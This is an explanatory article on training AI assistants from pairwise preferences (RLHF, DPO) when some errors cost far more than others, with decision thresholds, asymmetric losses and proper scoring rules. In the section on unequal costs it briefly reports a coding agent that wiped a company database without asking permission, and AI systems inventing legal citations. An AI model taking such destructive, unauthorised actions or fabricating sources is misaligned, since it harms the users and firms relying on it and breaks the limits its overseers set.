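# Training AI assistants from pairwise preferences when some mistakes cost far more than others

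## How are assistants trained on preferences, and what are lopsided error costs?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as language models, programs that learn to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. Prediction alone makes a poor assistant. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about it, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its replies about the subject. Developers therefore train the model further, towards the kind of reply people prefer. People compare two of the model's replies to the same prompt, and the records of which one they preferred are called *pairwise preference data*. The best-known way to train on this data is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

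A pairwise comparison records which of two replies is better, but not by how much. This hardly matters for a poem. In medicine, law or software operations, one wrong answer can do more damage than a hundred clumsy ones, so the size of the difference is most of what a user cares about. Whether training on order alone can produce an assistant that accounts for these lopsided error costs is partly a statistical question and partly an experimental one.

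### From a comparison to a score

Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on RLHF, gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One reply names Rayleigh scattering and adds that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and the dataset gains a triple, $(x, y_w, y_l)$, which contains the prompt, the winning reply and the losing reply. The triple does not record how much better the winning reply was.

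Developers like pairwise comparisons because people find them easy to make. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may have no idea whether a reply deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be sure which of two replies is safer or more accurate.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a pipeline that later assistants copied. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the language model to imitate. They then ranked four to nine of the model's replies to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four replies yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so the labels are quite noisy.

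Besides ranking replies, the contractors gave each one an overall mark from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. The formula that trained the scoring model used only the winner of each pair, not these marks and answers. For a time the team also asked contractors whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it took too much guessing about how customers would use the text. When a request brought helpfulness and safety into conflict, contractors prioritized helpfulness in labeling the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

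Feedback that gives only the order of two replies is called *ordinal*, and feedback that also gives the size of the difference is called *cardinal*. Some developers collect cardinal feedback. Annotators for early versions of Claude, for example, used an eight-point scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". But according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of the same course, almost everyone reduces these grades to ordinal feedback before training, with one chosen and one rejected reply, and stores any ratings separately.

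To get from wins and losses to a number for each reply, developers need an assumption about how judges choose. The standard one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that item 1 beats item 2 at $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any number, turns this into

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

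The log-odds of a win equal the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

A *reward model* is a model that learns such scores from preference data. In practice it is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to making the following loss small on average over the records:

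$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

| Winner's score minus loser's score | Predicted chance of the recorded choice | Loss | Strength of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 (right order) | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 (undecided) | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 (wrong order) | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which measures how strongly one record pushes the two scores apart in the direction of the judge's choice. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin push them very little.

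The formula uses only the differences between scores for replies to the same prompt. Zhao proves that adding ten points to the score of every reply to a given prompt changes neither the predictions nor the loss, so a score of −5 means nothing by itself. Before the next stage, Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting all scores so that the example answers written by the contractors averaged zero.

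### From a score to an assistant

In the reinforcement learning stage the assistant writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Left unchecked, this goes wrong. The reward model has seen judgements on a limited range of replies, and an assistant that strays far from that range can find text that scores well because of the reward model's mistakes. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If $\pi$ stands for the assistant, as a probability distribution over replies, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model from which training started, the goal is to maximise

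$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where both averages run over prompts and over the assistant's own replies. The second average is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is zero when the assistant behaves exactly like the starting model, and it grows as the assistant comes to favour replies that the starting model would seldom give. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drift.

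This problem has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training adjusts the starting model's reply probabilities in favour of replies with high scores. If the starting model would give two replies equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the trained assistant gives a reply that scores two points higher about seven times as often as the other. With a gap of four points, it gives the higher-scoring reply about 55 times as often.

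So the size of a score gap, which no single record contained, now determines how thoroughly training suppresses a bad reply. The first term of the objective is a plain average, which weights each loss by its probability. Leaving the penalty aside, a 1% risk of losing 50 points counts the same as losing half a point every time. This would be a sensible way to handle rare disasters if scores measured harm, but they come from a model fitted to wins and losses, and what can be inferred about size from those records has to be argued separately.

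Rafailov and colleagues introduced *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO rearranges the solution above to compute a reply's score from the assistant itself, as $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a constant that cancels within each pair, and uses that score in the same Bradley–Terry loss.

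### In what sense the training is symmetric

Each record contains one winning reply and one losing reply. Because $\sigma(-t)=1-\sigma(t)$, a reward model that gives one reply an 88% chance of winning gives the other 12%, regardless of their order in the file. The same formula applies whether a reply reassures or warns, and whether it answers or refuses.

The loss also does not depend on what was wrong with the losing reply. Suppose the replies in one pair differ by a spelling mistake, while those in another differ by a decimal point in a drug dose, and the larger dose would be fatal. If a half-trained reward model misranks both pairs by two points, the table above gives the same values for each. Each pair adds 2.13 to the loss and pushes on the scores with a strength of 0.88. DPO has the same limitation. It gives pairs unequal weight, which Rafailov and colleagues found important for keeping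 the model from degenerating, but the weight depends on how badly the current model misranks the pair, not on how much harm the losing reply would do.

Although the training formula has this symmetry, the finished reward model may score the two pairs differently. If judges disagree about the spelling but agree about the dose, a model fitted to many such records will score the two doses further apart than the two spellings. That gap reflects how consistently judges choose, which may or may not match how much harm is at stake.

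### Errors with unequal costs

Costs and preferences are different kinds of quantity, and Lambert traces them to different fields. Costs come from control engineering, where they are physical, measurable and given in advance, while preferences are relations between options in a person's mind and shift with context and framing. RLHF treats both as equivalent to rewards. This does little harm when all the errors in a task are about equally bad.

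An assistant's errors often differ in cost. The *cost ratio* is the cost of the worse kind of error divided by the cost of the milder kind. When the ratio is 1, only the number of errors matters. When it is 50, an assistant that makes one severe error instead of ten mild ones makes fewer errors but does five times as much damage.

How an assistant words its answer also matters, because a warning gives the user a chance to catch a mistake. A *confident error* is a wrong answer given without a warning, a question or an offer to defer. An assistant can avoid that risk through *abstention*, which means declining to answer, saying "I don't know" or passing the case to a person. Assistants trained on preferences can still abstain. When Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT to reply "I have no comment" if it was unsure, it tended to say nothing useful rather than state a falsehood confidently,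 and did so more than the GPT-3 model they had built it from. But abstention leaves a user who needed an answer without one.

Lopsided error costs are easy to find in fields where people now use assistants. In medicine, the standard example is an emergency that sounds minor, where bad advice keeps the patient at home. Researchers have tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, on such decisions, and the section on medical triage covers their study.

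In law, the notorious error is the invented citation, which can do far more harm than a clumsy paragraph that takes an hour to edit. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case over citations that an AI system had made up, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a public database's count of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving AI-fabricated material.

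Software agents, which carry out commands as well as writing text, can destroy data faster than anyone can step in. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the code editor Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Asking for permission first would have taken a few moments of somebody's attention.

Real cases like these seldom come with agreed numbers, so a hypothetical one helps. Suppose that 10% of the patients who describe a particular set of symptoms to a health assistant have an emergency, and nothing in the descriptions shows which ones. The assistant can either reassure a patient or send them to hospital. Reassuring a patient who has an emergency costs 20, and sending a patient without one to hospital costs 1.

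| | Patient has an emergency (10%) | Patient has no emergency (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reassure** | 20 | 0 |
| **Send to hospital** | 0 | 1 |

The units are arbitrary, and each zero marks the better action for that patient, so the other entries count only the extra cost of choosing wrongly. The cost ratio is 20. Doctors call the first mistake *under-triage*, judging a case less urgent than it is, and the second *over-triage*. The figures are chosen for easy arithmetic, and a hospital, an insurer and a parent might each replace the 20 in the top left corner with a different number.

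## What is the best decision when one error costs more than the other?

In the triage example, each patient has a 10% chance of an emergency, so reassurance costs 0.1 × 20 = 2 on average and a hospital visit costs 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The assistant should therefore send all of these patients to hospital. Over a thousand patients, that policy causes 900 needless visits, at a total cost of 900. Reassuring everyone would be right for 900 patients, and so score 90% on a test of accuracy, but it would miss 100 emergencies, at a total cost of 2,000.

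Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle that the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost, which is the sum of the costs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. It can therefore be right to act as if something were true when it is probably false. Elkan's example is a bank that declines a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

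### The cost threshold

With only two actions, the comparison comes down to a single number. Let $p$ be the probability of an emergency, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of missing one and $C_{\text{alarm}}$ the cost of a false alarm. Reassurance costs $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$ on average and the hospital costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{alarm}}$, so the hospital is at least as good when

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{alarm}} \le p\,C_{\text{miss}}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p \;\ge\; \frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

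The fraction on the right is the *cost threshold*. In the example it is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The threshold depends only on the cost ratio, because a ratio of $k$ gives $1/(1+k)$.

| Cost ratio | Send to hospital if the chance of an emergency is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 99 | 1% |

People who disagree about the cost ratio can therefore still agree about what to do. At a 10% chance of an emergency, sending the patient to the hospital is the better choice for any ratio above 9. An insurer who puts the ratio at 12 and a parent who puts it at 50 would both choose the hospital, while someone who puts it at 5 would reassure the patient.

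All the entries in a cost table should be measured from the same starting point, but this is easy to get wrong, as Elkan found in a published set of German loan data. Its table assigned a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 to correct decisions. The 5 is money lost and the 1 is profit forgone, so their starting points differ. Suppose the bank accepts one good and one bad applicant and rejects one of each. It gains 1 and loses 5, ending up 4 down. Four good loans would have left it 4 up, a difference of 8, but the table gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6. The triage table has the same form, but it still gives the right action for each patient, because subtracting a constant from both entries in a column doesn't change the difference between the actions.

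### Asking, deferring and abstaining

An assistant usually has more than two options. Suppose it can pass the patient to a nurse who always settles the case correctly, at a cost of 0.3 per patient. Reassuring the patient then has the lowest expected cost only if the chance of an emergency is below 1.5%, and sending them straight to hospital has the lowest only if it is above 70%. Between those values, including at 10%, the assistant should pass the patient to the nurse.

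Pauker and Kassirer worked out a pair of thresholds like this for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the upper one, and test in between. The thresholds depend on the risks and benefits of the treatment and on how reliable and how dangerous the test is.

A follow-up question helps only if some answer would change the decision. Suppose half of the patients in the example would answer yes to a question, and the chance of an emergency is 14% for them and 6% for those who answer no. Both figures are above the 4.8% threshold, so the assistant sends everyone to hospital anyway and asking doesn't help. If the figures are instead 18% and 2%, the assistant can reassure the patients who answer no, which lowers the average cost from 0.9 to 0.61.

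For questions with many possible answers, there is a simpler scheme. Give the assistant 1 point for a right answer, take away $\lambda$ points for a wrong one, and give it 0 for abstaining. If its best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p-\lambda(1-p)$ on average. This is positive only when

$$p \;>\; \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

This is *Chow's rule*, after C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper examined when a pattern-recognition system should decline to decide. With a penalty of 1, the assistant should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of 3 and 95% for a penalty of 19. Researchers have also used these points as a training reward, which a later section covers. If abstaining also carries a penalty, $c$, because it leaves the user without help, the threshold drops to $(\lambda-c)/(1+\lambda)$.

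This form of Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every wrong answer. In the triage example, "no emergency" is 90% likely to be right, which is above the 83% threshold for a penalty of 5, so the assistant would reassure the patient. A penalty above 9 would make it abstain, but it would then also abstain on harmless questions where its answer was 90% likely to be right. An assistant that handles both kinds of question must take into account how harmful an error would be, as well as how likely it is.

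### Estimating a quantity

Some answers are quantities, such as a dose, a delivery date or the height of a flood. Let $\theta$ be the true value and $d$ the estimate. The simplest way to make errors in one direction cost more is the *linear-linear loss*, which charges a fixed price per unit of error on each side:

$$L(d,\theta)=\begin{cases} c_{\text{under}}\,(\theta-d) & \text{if } d<\theta,\\ c_{\text{over}}\,(d-\theta) & \text{if } d\ge\theta.\end{cases}$$

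To find the best estimate, consider raising $d$ a little. Write $F(d)$ for the probability that the true value is at or below $d$. With that probability, the increase adds to an overestimate and costs $c_{\text{over}}$ per unit. Otherwise it shrinks an underestimate and saves $c_{\text{under}}$ per unit. Raising the estimate pays until the two balance:

$$c_{\text{over}}\,F(d)=c_{\text{under}}\,\big(1-F(d)\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad F(d)=\frac{c_{\text{under}}}{c_{\text{under}}+c_{\text{over}}}.$$

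The best estimate is therefore a *quantile*, a value with a given share of the probability below it. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) points out that this holds whatever the shape of the distribution. With equal costs, the best estimate is the median. If underestimates cost 20 times as much as overestimates, it is roughly the 95th percentile, which leaves a 1/21 chance that the true value is higher, the same cost threshold as in the triage example. In 1978, Koenker and Bassett used this loss to develop *quantile regression*, which learns a chosen quantile directly from data.

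Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, applies the idea to floods in eastern Australia. The head of the country's insurance council had said that 3% of spending on such disasters goes to prevention and planning and 97% to clean-up. Cressie suggests that forecasters might therefore use the 97th percentile of their forecast for a river's peak when towns have to decide whether to evacuate. If the forecast is normally distributed around 8 metres with a standard deviation of half a metre, that means planning for about 8.9 metres. The 97% is a rough stand-in for the relative cost of predicting too low, since a split of total spending does not show what one more centimetre of error would cost.

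Under linear-linear loss, an error of three metres costs three times as much as an error of one. Large errors are often worse than that. Varian introduced a loss for such cases in *A Bayesian approach to real estate assessment* (1975). It has the name LINEX because it is roughly linear on one side and exponential on the other:

$$L(d,\theta)=e^{a(d-\theta)}-a(d-\theta)-1.$$

When $a$ is positive, overestimates have a larger loss than underestimates of the same size. With $a=1$, the loss is 0.72 for an estimate one unit too high and 0.37 for an estimate one unit too low, a ratio of about 2. For errors of three units, the losses are 16.1 and 2.05, a ratio of almost 8. When $a$ is negative, underestimates have the larger loss, as with the river.

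Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, gives the best estimate under this loss. The average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[L]=e^{ad}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-a\theta}\big]-a\big(d-\mathbb{E}[\theta]\big)-1.$$

Setting its slope in $d$ to zero gives $a\,e^{ad}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{-a\theta}]=a$, and therefore

$$d^{*}=-\frac{1}{a}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-a\theta}\big].$$

For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average inside the logarithm is $e^{-a\mu+a^2\sigma^2/2}$, so

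$$d^{*}=\mu-\frac{a\sigma^2}{2}.$$

(The general expression reappears as *entropic risk* in the section on risk-averse reinforcement learning.)

### Why the best estimate is biased on purpose

Both losses move the best estimate away from the more serious error. An unbiased estimate, which is right on average, results in too many of the more serious errors and too few of the less serious ones. The size of the shift, or safety margin, depends on uncertainty. Someone who knows the true value needs no margin, but as the distribution spreads out, more of it falls on the side of the more serious error. For a normal distribution, the margin grows in proportion to the standard deviation under linear-linear loss. Under LINEX it grows with the variance, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the margin.

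Christoffersen and Diebold also calculated what it costs to ignore this and report the mean. Their formulas for normal distributions give the following average losses under LINEX:

| Degree of asymmetry × standard deviation | Loss from the best estimate | Loss from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.133 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 89 |

The mean is nearly as good as the best estimate when uncertainty is low, but much worse when uncertainty is high. A fixed safety margin is also unreliable. Suppose that $a=1$ and a forecaster always shifts the estimate by 0.5, which is right for the usual variance of 1. If the variance drops to 0.1, the average loss is 0.138 with the fixed margin, 0.051 with the plain mean, and 0.050 with the best estimate. Similarly, an assistant that is equally cautious about everything can do worse on easy questions than one that is not cautious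 at all.

LINEX can also be too severe. Beck, Specia and Cohn (2016), in *Exploring Prediction Uncertainty in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, predicted how long translators would need to correct machine-translated sentences. On English–German data, setting $a$ to −0.75 gave losses of around ten million, so they used a milder value. For some heavy-tailed distributions, the average in Zellner's formula is infinite and no finite estimate is best under LINEX, but the quantile is still finite.

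Zellner's main concern was how economists judged forecasters. A forecaster who loses more from errors in one direction should make biased forecasts, but many studies had treated bias as a sign of irrationality. In the records that Zellner discusses, almost all forecasters had underestimated inflation, and most had overestimated economic growth. If they were minimising LINEX loss, the value of $a$ could be inferred from their average error. But as Zellner concedes, the same errors could come from an unusual period or from irrationality, and the cause cannot be determined from past errors alone. An evaluator who finds that an assistant leans towards caution has the same difficulty in working out whether unequal losses explain it, and what those losses are.

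### Two places to bring in the costs

A developer can build the severity of each error into training, so that the system learns the best decision directly. Quantile regression does this for quantities. For yes-or-no decisions, the developer can give more weight to the cases where a mistake is worse, and Elkan proves how much more. If a learning method normally decides at 50%, the developer can lower the threshold to 1/21 by keeping only one in twenty of the non-emergencies in the training data, or by giving each of them a weight of 1/20.

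The alternative is to learn the probabilities from the data as they are and apply the costs afterwards. Elkan recommended this for the methods common in 2001, because changing the balance of the training data had little effect on what they learned. Applying the costs afterwards also means they can change without retraining, and a single model of the probabilities can serve many sets of costs at once. Beck and colleagues describe a company that publishes machine translations of its product reviews and might revise its costs as it sees how sales respond. An assistant used by both hospitals and novelists would need to apply different costs for different users.

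Elkan gives a formula for correcting probabilities when the population changes. It assumes that emergencies look the same in both populations and differ only in how common they are. Suppose a model is trained in a clinic where 20% of patients have emergencies, and it gives one patient a 10% chance of having an emergency. If the same description comes from a user of an app where only 2% have emergencies, the chance is about 0.9%. That is below the cost threshold, so the right decision changes from sending the person to hospital to reassuring them.

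### How to reward honest probabilities

Applying costs afterwards works only if the probabilities are accurate, so training needs a way to score them. Some natural scoring methods favor inaccurate probabilities. Suppose the score is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of an emergency is 10%, a forecaster does better by giving no warning at all, because saying 10% is off by 0.18 on average and saying 0% is off by only 0.10.

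A *proper scoring rule* is one under which honest reporting scores best on average. The *Brier score* achieves this by squaring the distance. If the true probability is $p$ and the stated one is $x$, the average penalty is

$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2=p(1-p)+(x-p)^2,$$

which is smallest when $x=p$. The *logarithmic score* is also proper. It charges $-\log x$ if the event happens and $-\log(1-x)$ if it does not, and it is much harder on misplaced certainty. Saying 1% when the truth is 10% raises the average Brier penalty by 9% and the average logarithmic penalty by 44%.

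Schervish showed in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) how these scores relate to decisions. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) illustrates the result with a person who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. They may have to decide whether to take an umbrella, drive or accept a bet, but do not yet know which of these decisions they will face. A sensible way to value the 30% is to average the losses over all the decisions it might guide. Schervish's theorem implies that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule is an average of this kind.

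In symbols, take a decision with cost threshold $t$, and scale its costs so that a false alarm costs $t$ and a miss costs $1-t$. Someone who states the probability $x$ acts whenever $x$ is at least $t$. If the event happens, that person suffers a miss in every decision with a threshold above $x$. If it does not happen, they suffer a false alarm in every decision with a threshold of $x$ or below. Giving each threshold a weight $w(t)$ and adding up the losses yields

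$$S(x,\text{event})=\int_x^1 (1-t)\,w(t)\,dt, \qquad S(x,\text{no event})=\int_0^x t\,w(t)\,dt.$$

A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, and a weight of $1/(t(1-t))$, which is large when $t$ is near 0 or 1, gives the logarithmic score.

Choosing a proper scoring rule therefore means guessing which cost ratios will come up. The Brier score puts only a tenth of its weight on thresholds below 10%, which correspond to cost ratios above 9. Suppose a model estimates a probability of 44% when the true probability is 50%, and 4% when it is 10%. The Brier score penalizes both errors equally. In the triage example, the first error changes nothing, because the patient goes to hospital either way, but the second leads the assistant to reassure a patient it should have sent to hospital, at an average extra cost of 1.1.

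### When the two approaches give different answers

If the stated probabilities are correct, building the costs into training doesn't improve the decisions. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, prove a version of this for models fitted in the standard way, by minimising the logarithmic score. If the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities and has unlimited training data, moving the threshold gives the lowest-cost decisions at every cost ratio.

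A model that is too simple will make errors somewhere, and the costs determine where those errors do the least damage. Dmochowski and colleagues show this by using a straight line to separate two overlapping clouds of points whose ideal boundary is curved. The best line rotates as the cost ratio changes, and the lines for the two extreme ratios are at right angles, whereas moving the threshold only shifts the original line without rotating it. They also compared methods on data from 1,000 past loan applicants at a German bank. Fitting a simple model and then applying the costs earned an average of 3.0 Deutschmarks per applicant, while weighting the training cases by cost earned 19.8. These averages are noisy, with standard errors of about 15 to 18 marks, but a test comparing the methods applicant by applicant also favoured weighting.

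*Focused Information Criteria*, by Claeskens and Hjort (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about choosing between models. They compared 32 models of eye disease in 691 people with diabetes. A standard criterion picks one model for all purposes, but the model that best estimated the risk differed between four groups of patients.

A model that describes the data better overall can still lead to worse decisions, as Beck and colleagues found. On all three of their language pairs, flexible models that allowed for lopsided distributions had better logarithmic scores than a standard model. But the flexible models did worse than the standard one under LINEX loss, which the team used to penalize underestimates of correction time. Beck and colleagues suspect that the flexible models underestimated uncertainty, which made the safety margins too small. The formula may also have contributed, because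 it used only the mean and variance. This is exact for normal distributions but sets the margin too low for distributions with a long upper tail.

Language models are far more flexible than a straight line, so the limits of simple models may matter less for them. Scarce data is harder to avoid, because costly cases are often rare and weighting them heavily makes a model depend on a handful of examples. If 100 emergencies among 1,000 patients each count 20 times as much as the other cases, a common formula gives an effective sample size of about 206 equally weighted patients. In the experiments of Dmochowski and colleagues, building in the costs helped little on datasets of 306 and 748 cases. On two datasets with tens of thousands of cases, a method that minimised the costs almost directly did clearly better than moving the threshold.

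Too little data can also be a problem when the costs are applied afterwards, but only when the probability is near the threshold. In the triage example, an assistant that puts the chance of an emergency at 60% when it is really 40% still makes the right decision, because both figures are well above the 4.8% threshold. But an estimate of 5% based on 100 similar patients has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be on either side of the threshold. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 1,900 patients.

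## Can pairwise preferences show how much worse one error is?

Setting a decision threshold based on the severity of errors requires a number for how bad each error is. RLHF doesn't supply those numbers, only a reward model fitted to records of which of two replies raters preferred. If the assistant is to treat a missed emergency as 20 times as bad as a needless hospital visit, that ratio has to come from those records.

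A reward model can represent how much worse one error is than another. Its output can be any number, so it could score a needless visit at −1 and a missed emergency at −20 or −20,000. Whether the records determine which number is right is a separate question, which statisticians call *identification*. Data identify a quantity if different values of it would have produced different data. If judges would make the same choices whether a missed emergency were 20 or 20,000 times as bad as a needless visit, their records can't show which ratio is right, and neither can more records of the same kind.

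### The best-fitting score gap

Suppose many judges compare the same two replies, and a share $p$ of them prefers the first. If the reward model scores the first reply $g$ points above the second, its average loss on these records is

$$L(g) = -p\log\sigma(g) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-g).$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(g)-p$. It is zero when the predicted share equals the actual one, so the best-fitting gap is

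$$g^{*}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Share of judges who prefer the reply | Best-fitting score gap | How many times as often the trained assistant gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 999 |

The last column assumes that the starting model gives both replies equally often and that the price of drift, $\beta$, is 1.

The formula depends only on $p$. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) reach the same conclusion in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* without assuming that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. However the records were produced, the preference information in them is one probability for each pair of replies. Training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to these in KL divergence. The harm a reply would do can therefore affect its score only by changing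 how many judges choose it.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate the problem with two comparisons. The losing reply has an obvious spelling error in one and dangerously wrong medical advice in the other. Nearly all judges pick the better reply in both. If each losing reply loses 99% of the time, the gap in reward between the two replies is 4.6 in both comparisons, and the trained assistant gives the bad reply about once for every 99 times it gives the good one. That rate is tolerable for spelling errors but not for dangerous medical advice.

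An error that judges overlook does even worse. Suppose the wrong dose looks plausible to people without medical training, and only 60% of them prefer the correct reply. The gap is then 0.4, less than a tenth of the gap for the spelling error. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the replies are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. In Xing's model,

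$$\text{log-odds of choosing a reply} = \text{default} + \text{attention}\times\text{difference in value},$$

where the default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. With no default, a difference of 0.4 points at full attention and a difference of 50 points at an attention of 0.008 both produce a 60% share. About 65 judges are enough to establish fairly reliably which reply the majority prefers, but no number of judges can separate the two factors in the product. Xing proves that if attention can vary from pair to pair, any values that put the replies in the right order fit the shares perfectly. If defaults can vary too, any values at all will fit.

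### What judges of triage advice might be comparing

In the triage example, 10% of the patients have an emergency. Advising the whole group to go to hospital is better, with an average cost of 0.9 compared with 2 for the other advice.

Suppose the judges know how each case turned out and prefer the reply that proved right. Reassurance then wins 90% of the comparisons and scores 2.2 points higher, even though the other reply minimises cost. Under the same assumptions as in the table, an assistant trained on these scores reassures nine patients in ten, at an average cost of 1.89. This happens even though every record is accurate, because the records count each patient once, while the cost table weights a missed emergency 20 times as heavily as a false alarm.

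Suppose instead that the judges see only the description and weigh the stakes themselves. If 95% of them choose hospital for a patient with a 10% chance of an emergency, hospital scores 2.9 points higher, which is the right order. But the gap would be the same whether the judges put the cost ratio at 12 or at 50, since both ratios favour hospital for this patient. These records therefore can't settle whether the assistant should reassure a patient with a 3% chance, which is right at a ratio of 12 but wrong at 50.

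Judges might compare results or the decisions behind them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) shows how the two can conflict in a driving game where tunnels lead to random exits, one of which has a costly collision with a sheep. A judge who looks at results favours the drive that ended best, while one who looks at decisions favours the drive with the better choices, even if it had worse luck. Training people to judge in a particular way brought their choices close to it. When people had to apply the training in a new domain in a follow-up experiment, their choices failed to conform to one of the two ways of judging. Changing only the wording of the question worked less reliably than training within a single domain.

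Some human judges of chatbot replies may well go by the outcome and others by the stakes. If each group supplies half of the triage labels, the reassuring reply wins 47.5% of the comparisons and the hospital reply scores only 0.1 higher. The scores then make the two replies look almost equally good, which neither group believes.

### An impossibility theorem

The gap formula describes one training method, but Whitfill and Slocum prove a result about all methods that use only ordinal feedback. They suppose that a developer has preferences between whole assistants, and that limits on training determine which assistants are feasible. Under these assumptions, no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons of replies can return the developer's favourite feasible assistant for every possible preference and every feasible set.

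The proof needs just two prompts. Suppose one asks for a drug dose and the other for help with a cover letter. Only two assistants are feasible, and they behave identically on everything else. Assistant A gives the better dose, and assistant B gives the better letter. Two developers, a hospital and a publisher, agree on which reply to each prompt is better, but they value the improvements differently:

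| Developer | Value of the better dose | Value of the better letter | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 100 | 1 | A |
| Publisher | 1 | 5 | B |

The developers agree about each prompt, so their records are identical, with A winning on the dose and B winning on the letter. However large the dataset, an algorithm that receives only these records must return the same assistant to both developers, and that assistant will be wrong for one of them.

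A companion result specifies what the records would have to supply. If the developer's preferences satisfy some standard conditions of consistency, there is a score $r(x,y)$ for each reply $y$ to each prompt $x$ such that the developer prefers the assistant with the higher average total. Two sets of scores, $r_1$ and $r_2$, represent the same preferences exactly when

$$r_1(x,y)=a\,r_2(x,y)+b(x), \qquad a>0.$$

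A developer can therefore multiply all the scores by 7, or add 10 to every reply to the dose prompt, and still prefer the same assistants. Doubling the scores for the dose prompt alone can change that preference, because it changes how many better letters a better dose is worth. Ordinal comparisons within each prompt don't determine that number.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that an algorithm must fail for some developer, but not that it fails for most developers or by a large amount. It also concerns trade-offs between prompts, since an assistant that could give the best reply to every prompt would need only the order of the replies. Real training involves some trade-offs because the network is finite and the penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting model. In one DPO run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked, the loss rose on 27% of the validation prompts while the average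 loss fell. This is consistent with such trade-offs, although losses on unseen examples can rise for other reasons.

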